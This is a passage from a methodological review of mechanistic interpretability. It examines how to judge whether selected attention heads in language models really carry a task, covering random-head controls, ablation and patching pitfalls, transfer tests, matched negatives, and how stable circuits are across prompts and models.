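Steering can't establish that a model needs the selected heads, however many random sets they beat. Ablation gives stronger evidence of need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* defines "partial necessity" as removing a circuit harming the model significantly more than removing a random reference circuit does. The conclusion depends on the reference, and a comparison with random circuits of the same size is one of the easier tests to pass. Self-repair can also hide a model's dependence on the ablated heads.

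Critics often object that both kinds of experiment create activations the model never produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified one form of this problem in subspace patching, which replaces an activation's value along chosen directions with its value from another input. According to *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), they showed that such a patch can change the output through a dormant pathway that has no part in the behaviour under study.

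A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0 on normal inputs. Replacing the whole activation $(-1, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$ leaves the output unchanged. Replacing only its value along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

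$$(-1, 0) + \frac{1-(-1)}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1 and the output changes, although the model never uses that number to tell the two kinds of input apart.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. This dispute is about patching selected directions, so it bears only indirectly on experiments with whole heads. Copying a head's complete output from a real input can't mix directions within that head.

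Strong interventions on whole heads can put later layers into states that never occurred in training. A matched random control accounts for the disturbance that intervening on any comparable heads would cause, but not for the effect of a dormant pathway that only the selected heads can activate. If such a pathway exists, the selected set could beat every random set even though the model doesn't normally use that pathway.

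To reduce this risk, an experimenter can use replacement values from real inputs, weaken the intervention, or check that later activations stay within their usual range, as Zhang did. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions.

### Performing a named computation

Quirke tested whether heads that pass the usual checks carry a computation that an experimenter can move into another prompt. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The models answered questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, with 25 prompts of each type. Factual questions served as a control, for a total of 18 combinations of model and question type.

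There were four kinds of test:

- Quirke zeroed each head and looked for heads that damaged one question type more than any other, then combined the best five. The five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations. In two others they also caused broader damage, and in three they weren't selective.
- A simple classifier tried to identify the question type from the five heads' outputs. It was right in 76% to 93% of cases.
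- With the heads ablated, Quirke restored their normal outputs either at the prompt's tokens only or at the answer's tokens only, and measured how much of the damage this repaired.
- Quirke copied the heads' outputs from a prompt that asked for one operation into a matched prompt that asked for the opposite one.

If the heads carried the operation, the transfer in the last test should have moved the answer towards the source prompt's operation, and more than the control transfers did. One control used a source prompt with the same operation as the target, another used a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation, and a third made a random change of the same size.

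When Quirke copied the output of Qwen's best clock-time head from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them, the head seems to have carried over the first prompt's general context rather than the instruction to add. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in the same-operation control, and implausible answers became more likely too. Clock times had looked like a favourable case because ablating the five heads did 1.875 nats of damage on these questions and at most 0.486 on any other type. Restoring the best head's normal output at the prompt's tokens also repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it.

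Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations without factual questions. The main results include eight heads or head sets that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored at the prompt's tokens, but none of these passed the transfer test. In five cases the source answer's log-probability hardly changed or fell, and in three it changed about as much with the controls. The eight cases overlap, since they come from five combinations and two are five-head sets containing a head that Quirke also tested alone.

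Quirke also compared selected and random head sets for some combinations, and the selected sets beat the random ones. Beating random heads therefore did not guarantee that a head's output would carry a computation elsewhere. Whether heads looked selective could also depend on the measure. Ablating Qwen's arithmetic heads looked selective in log-probability, which fell by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on other questions. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts, ablation reduced the share of exactly right answers by 9.2 percentage points, but it also reduced the share on other questions, mostly about times, by up to 10 points.

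A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one. The model's other heads still process the target prompt, so they may outweigh one to five heads that do carry the operation. Quirke tried to check whether the method could detect a transferable computation at all. Adding a known task direction to Qwen's residual stream raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a small model trained for the purpose, overriding the prompt succeeded 94% of the time, against 33% for the strongest random control, but only one of three training runs had produced a state suitable for the test. Neither result involved moving a head's output in a large model, so Quirke doesn't claim that the heads lack a transferable computation.

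### Rewrites, matched negatives and cheap alternatives

Most named roles can fail simpler tests that don't require moving activations between prompts. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "mechanistic unit tests" of this kind. The effect of an intervention should survive irrelevant rewording and disappear on matched negatives (similar prompts to which the proposed mechanism doesn't apply), and the intervention should leave other behaviour intact. Its effect should also exceed that of simple alternatives with the same budget. In a controlled case study and a small pilot with DistilGPT2, testing only the target behaviour missed failures involving particular words and negation.

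Suppose 20 selected heads seem to detect praise in film reviews. If they do, ablating them should have the same effect on "The film was good" and "The movie was good". "The film was not good" would be a matched negative, because it contains the same positive word without the praise. If ablation has the same effect on that sentence too, the heads probably respond to the word "good" rather than to praise.

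Random heads are one simple alternative to the selected set. Others could be the 20 heads that write the longest vectors or the 20 that attend most to adjectives, which are probably harder to beat than random heads. If one of these does as well as the selected set, a more elaborate ranking has no advantage on this task.

The proposal also plots the effect on the target against damage to other behaviour as the intervention gets stronger, and calls the result a specificity frontier. Accounting for this damage can change the outcome of a comparison with random heads. Suppose both sets shift 60% of answers at full strength, but the selected heads lower accuracy on other tasks by 2 points and the random heads lower it by 15. The sets tie on target effect alone, but if the random heads can shift only 10% of answers before accuracy on other tasks falls by 2 points, the selected set is much better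 for controlling the model.

### What a tie can mean

A tie between selected and random heads can have several causes, depending on whether both sets had a large effect or neither did. If random heads change the output as much as the selected ones, the intervention works without the ranking. The pool may also contain effective heads that the ranking missed. If neither set has an effect, the experiment may have been unable to detect one.

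| Possible cause of a tie | How to check |
|---|---|
| Too few draws | See whether the interval for the difference excludes every effect large enough to matter |
| A saturated measure | Apply an intervention known to work and see whether the score moves |
| A blunt intervention | Compare the sets at weaker strengths |
| Redundancy | Ablate more heads together, or leave only the selected heads working |
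| No special role | See whether the tie survives the other checks |

With few draws, a close match between two averages can be a coincidence. Kadir and Sonntag's most necessary set of heads had a steering score of 0.148, and its 20 layer-matched random sets averaged 0.147, but the 95% interval for the random average runs from 0.024 to 0.271. The selected heads could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than the average random set. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 across draws, so narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 110 draws.

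To check whether a measure is saturated, researchers need an intervention that should change it regardless of the heads, such as greying out the photograph in Kadir and Sonntag's grid test. If greying out the photograph had changed nothing, a tie at zero between the chosen and random heads would have meant little.

Very strong interventions can erase the differences between head sets. *poking and editing the circuits*, a forum post about a toy network, describes a test of whether parts of the network respond to interventions as the whole does. Most parts passed when the author pushed activations far beyond their normal range, probably because the network's tanh function flattens out at extreme values, which makes different parts behave alike. Softmax flattens out similarly under a very strong bias, which may explain Kadir and Sonntag's steering tie. The tie persisted when they drew more random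 sets but mostly disappeared in their small pilot with a weak bias.

Redundancy is harder to rule out. If other heads can take over, ablating the selected heads may have no effect, just like ablating random heads, even if the normal model uses the selected ones. Ablating more heads at once may reveal their role, but it also adds general damage. Gandikota and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, leaving 32 selected heads as almost the only route to the image. This result doesn't depend on the backup heads, but it tests whether the selected heads are enough for the task, not whether the normal model needs them.

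"No special role" is the most likely explanation only after these checks, and only for the tested task and intervention. A head set that ties with random heads in steering may still be clearly necessary in a masking test, as Kadir and Sonntag found.

### One ranking, one model and one set of prompts

A comparison with random heads doesn't measure how much the selected set would change with other prompts or another scoring method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied this variation in circuits made up of connections between components, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on up to three simple language tasks.

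For the naming task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. When a common fast approximation was used to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 inputs still has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is enough to reorder components with similar scores.

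Méloux and colleagues then resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrase test left out one of the three tasks. Resampling may have given a lower index partly because each resample omits about 37% of the original prompts, so it is effectively a smaller dataset.

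Changing the method could matter far more. In one comparison on Llama, a circuit had an overlap index of 0.071 with the median circuit. The two contained nine and six connections and shared only one. Several different circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well, so low overlap doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, but a single result shouldn't be treated as the only circuit.

Head rankings based on attention seem much more repeatable. In Kadir and Sonntag's study, rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The overlap fell to a median of 84 heads when the images switched between comics and photographs, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the score read attention from different tokens. Li and Subramani found an even stronger dependence on method. The circuits their two scoring methods gave for the same task had an average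 Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits one of those methods gave for different tasks.

Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the prompts, reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap, and testing other settings and interventions. For head sets, one could rerun the ranking on each resample, draw new random sets matched to each selected set, and report the range of the selected heads' lead over the random ones. This would show whether the ranking method produces the lead consistently or only for one list of heads.

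Repeating the ranking in one model doesn't show that the result holds in others. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, so a result that is stable in a small model may not be stable in a larger one. Huang's specificity result changed even between GPT-2 small and its close relative DistilGPT2. A claim about models in general needs experiments on more models, because even a thousand random head sets in one model count as a single observation for that claim.
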